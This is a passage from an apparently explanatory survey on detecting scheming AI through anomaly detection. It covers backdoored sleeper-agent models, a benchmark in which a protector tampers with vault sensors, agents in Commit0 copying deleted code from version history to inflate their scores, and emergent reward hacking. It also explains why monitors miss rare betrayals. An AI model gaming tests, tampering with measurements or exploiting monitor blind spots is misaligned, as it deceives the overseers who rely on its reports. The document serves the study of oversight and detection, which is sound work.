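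The amount of training on a fault also affects how easy it is to detect. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted a fixed-tag backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.78 after 1,024 training examples, 0.90 after 2,048 and 0.94 after 4,096. They scored only cases in which the model behaved as intended, so the rise is not simply due to the backdoor working more often. This detector might do even worse on a motive that had no training examples of its own. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every stage, so the problem need not affect every method.

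Results do not always carry over even from one planted fault to another. Anthropic detected "sleeper agents", models with a planted habit of turning hostile, using a simple probe trained on contrasting statements. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe for their quirky models and found it much less effective, with an average AUROC of 0.64 for Mistral. They trained it on misconceptions instead of deception, which may explain part of the drop. They warn that detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks, and recommend testing them on something close to the intended use.

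Jenner and colleagues suggest adversarial examples as a possibly better stand-in for scheming. These are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model by exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. There is preliminary evidence that functional attribution can distinguish them from clean inputs. When images were mapped by how similarly their losses responded to changes in the model's weights, adversarial images formed separate groups from clean ones.

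### Two reasons for one answer

Christiano's post proposes a more natural test that uses mechanisms a language model already has. The detector gets many cases where a familiar mechanism produced some behaviour, and has to flag cases where a different mechanism produced the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Familiar mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story answers a factual question wrongly | The model does not know the answer | The model thinks the character does not know, or would lie |
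| A character screams | The model attributes fear to the character | It attributes excitement instead |
| The model agrees that at least one of two claims is true | It thinks the first is true | It thinks the second is true |
| A person gives consistent answers to two forms of a question | The model recognises that the question is the same | The answers match by coincidence |

The first pair is close to what ARC cares about, since in one case the model lacks the correct information and in the other it has that information but writes something false. The quirky models, with their Alice and Bob, are a planted version of this contrast.

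With natural pairs, it is hard to know which mechanism was at work. A researcher could ask the model the same question outside the story, and if it answers correctly there, the character's mistake is probably not due to the model's ignorance. But this evidence is less certain than knowing the mechanism because you planted a backdoor, and some pairs can't be checked this way. Jenner and colleagues list a benchmark of natural mechanisms among the projects they would like to see.

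A commenter on their post suggested a compromise. Researchers can search automatically for a nonsensical string that makes a model answer 170 to any sum. If they put the string in front of 78 + 92, the answer is correct, but presumably not because the model added the numbers. However, the model might still have added them, and since adding also gives 170, it is hard to tell how much the string contributed.

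### Small worlds

Christiano also proposed miniature versions of the vault, in which a program records everything that happens. One is a grid with walls, rocks and a diamond on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. A robot can push things around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up. The model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting position and the robot's actions. The detector must distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that push a diamond-coloured object in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate.

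Another uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Christiano places two sensors 50 cells apart along a diagonal, so a glider that passes the first reaches the second 200 steps later. In the trusted set, a single glider always causes both readings, while in the anomalous cases two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

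The second mechanism follows from how these worlds work, so nobody has to teach the model a faulty rule. ARC expected ELK to be easy in them, since an honest reporter should be no harder to learn than one that imitates a human observer. Simply training a classifier should therefore work. Solving them with MAD would be harder, but ARC thought such a solution was fairly likely to extend to more difficult cases.

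### A vault written in Python

The 2023 measurement-tampering benchmark of Roger and colleagues includes a small world much like these. A short program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and printed name. In one example, the protector leaves a rock as hard as the diamond in the vault and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond after the robber removes it.

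The benchmark has four tasks, each with a trusted set free of tampering and a larger untrusted set without true labels. The aim is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into a detector of fake successes, cases where every measurement is positive but the desired outcome did not happen.

| Task | What the measurements check | Training examples | Fake successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 8% |
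| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three inquiries | 3,825 | 13% |
| Edited texts | Whether the text has three features that a certain edit would add | 5,313 | 2% |
| Computer programs | Whether the program passes its test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

Roger and colleagues built the vault programs from 29 easy templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones. For the programming task, they limited the trusted set to functions of at most four lines. Both choices imitate a situation where people understand simple actions but not complicated ones.

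These faults are less artificial than a backdoor. The researchers put the tricks into the data, but the model presumably had to learn on its own how each trick affects the sensors. However, the data contained many examples of tampering, and the model did none of the tampering itself. The best results came on the vault, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic dataset. They also describe those results inconsistently, saying in one place that the best techniques nearly match a probe trained on the true answers and in another that the techniques do not come close.

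The benchmark attracted little follow-up work at first, although someone later released a trained predictor for the vault. Jenner and colleagues thought better methods probably existed, and wanted more tasks that were as hard as the programming task but came with strong reasons to think they could be solved. Without such reasons, a failure could mean either that the detector is weak or that the task can't be solved.

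### Misconduct that nobody planted

Some recent work comes closer to natural faults. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, looked for misconduct by AI agents without specifying what it would be. Their tool examines what agents do and ignores activations:

1. Split each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command.
2. Have a language model summarise the purpose of each action, leaving out details of the task.
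3. Place the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together.
4. Highlight the areas where one group of agents has more actions than the others, and let a person inspect examples.

The tool found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite deleted code. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some agents had copied it from there. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

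This is evidence that comparison with normal behaviour can expose a fault nobody had described. A judge with a list of known offences might have missed it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another test, the model labelled it "a routine investigation step" until they provided a report of the problem.

On Commit0 and two tests with known exploits, a reviewer following the tool's suggestions reached a confirmed case after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 when choosing at random. But these figures depend on how common the misconduct was. If only one action in a million were bad, a random search would take about a million tries, and even a 23-fold saving, the best of the three, would leave more than 40,000. The saving would probably be smaller, because a single action doesn't form a cluster on a map. The method could also miss an exploit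 that every group used equally, or one that involved the same actions as honest work.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that older forms of anomaly detection, which count visits to unusual states or check fixed constraints, are inherently insufficient for modern language models. It recommends analysing models' internal states, but tests of this approach still tend to use planted faults. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) creates the hacking by fine-tuning a model on examples of it, and trains its monitor on activations from both that model and a normal one.

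Better test material now exists. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI, studies models that discover reward hacks during training on programming tasks. The researchers have released some of the models and records of their behaviour. Detectors could be tested on these faults, which arose in training, without waiting for a schemer, although reward hacking in these models is presumably far more common than one case in a million.

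### One bad act in a million

Rarity is a problem even for a detector that works equally well on planted and natural faults. Let p be the share of acts that are bad, t the share of bad acts that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If one act in a million is bad, a detector that catches 99 per cent of bad acts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms for each bad act it catches. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless act in a million.

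The table shows the share of flags that are correct for a detector that catches 99 per cent of bad acts.

| Share of acts that are bad | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives | One in a million false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| One in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

Experiments usually resemble the top row or are easier. In Roger and colleagues' vault task, for example, fake successes made up 40 per cent of the cases used to evaluate the detectors. At the same settings, a detector can be very useful against common cheating but almost useless against a rare betrayal.

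If a model performs a million acts a day and 10,000 of them are flagged, reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take 833 hours, a day's work for more than 100 people. The reviewers would find about one bad act, provided they recognised it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention 5 per cent as an example of a false positive rate that users might choose. At that rate, the work would need more than 500 people.

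Developers could block flagged acts without reviewing them. A false positive rate of 1 per cent would then block one harmless request in a hundred, which might be acceptable for some purposes. Developers could also block an act only when several detectors flag it. If three detectors each had the 99 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false positive rate above, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 97 per cent of bad acts and wrongly flag only one harmless act in a million. But activation detectors tend to fail on the same tasks, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Xu's whitelist could in theory reach a similarly low false positive rate, but only with few features and inputs that keep coming from the same distribution.

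### What a high AUROC leaves out

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in how many false alarms they raise. Suppose detector A scores 99 per cent of anomalies above every normal case, and the other 1 per cent below every normal case. Detector B gives all anomalies the same score, and 1 per cent of normal cases score higher. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. With a suitable threshold, A catches 99 per cent of anomalies with no false alarms, while B can't catch any without also flagging 1 per cent of normal cases.

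Real detectors usually fall in between. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches only about 7 per cent of anomalies at a false positive rate of one in a million. To catch 99 per cent at that rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.9999997.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge whether transcripts contained reward hacking. The researchers told the models what to look for, so these judges are not anomaly detectors, but the same arithmetic applies. Three of them had an AUROC of about 0.96. At the same threshold, their false positive rates were 2.2, 3.5 and 9.4 per cent, though the last of these judges saw fewer of the transcripts. If one transcript in a million contained a hack, judges with these rates would raise between 22,000 and 94,000 false alarms for each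 hack, even if they caught every one.

A single overall score can also hide a weakness on realistic material. Two of the datasets contain transcripts of agents using tools over many turns. The four strongest judges that covered every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on those two than on the rest. Quan and colleagues caution that those transcripts also differed in length, task and type of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

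The number of test cases limits how low a false positive rate we can confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on 5,000 harmless cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its false positive rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. If one act in a million is bad, that could still mean 600 false alarms for each bad act. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million harmless cases without a false alarm.

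Harmless cases are plentiful, but natural betrayals are much harder to collect. To be equally confident that a detector catches 99 per cent of them, researchers would need to test it on about 300, and it would have to catch every one. If one act in a million were a betrayal, they would have to search about 300 million acts to find that many, and identify the betrayals without relying on the detector.
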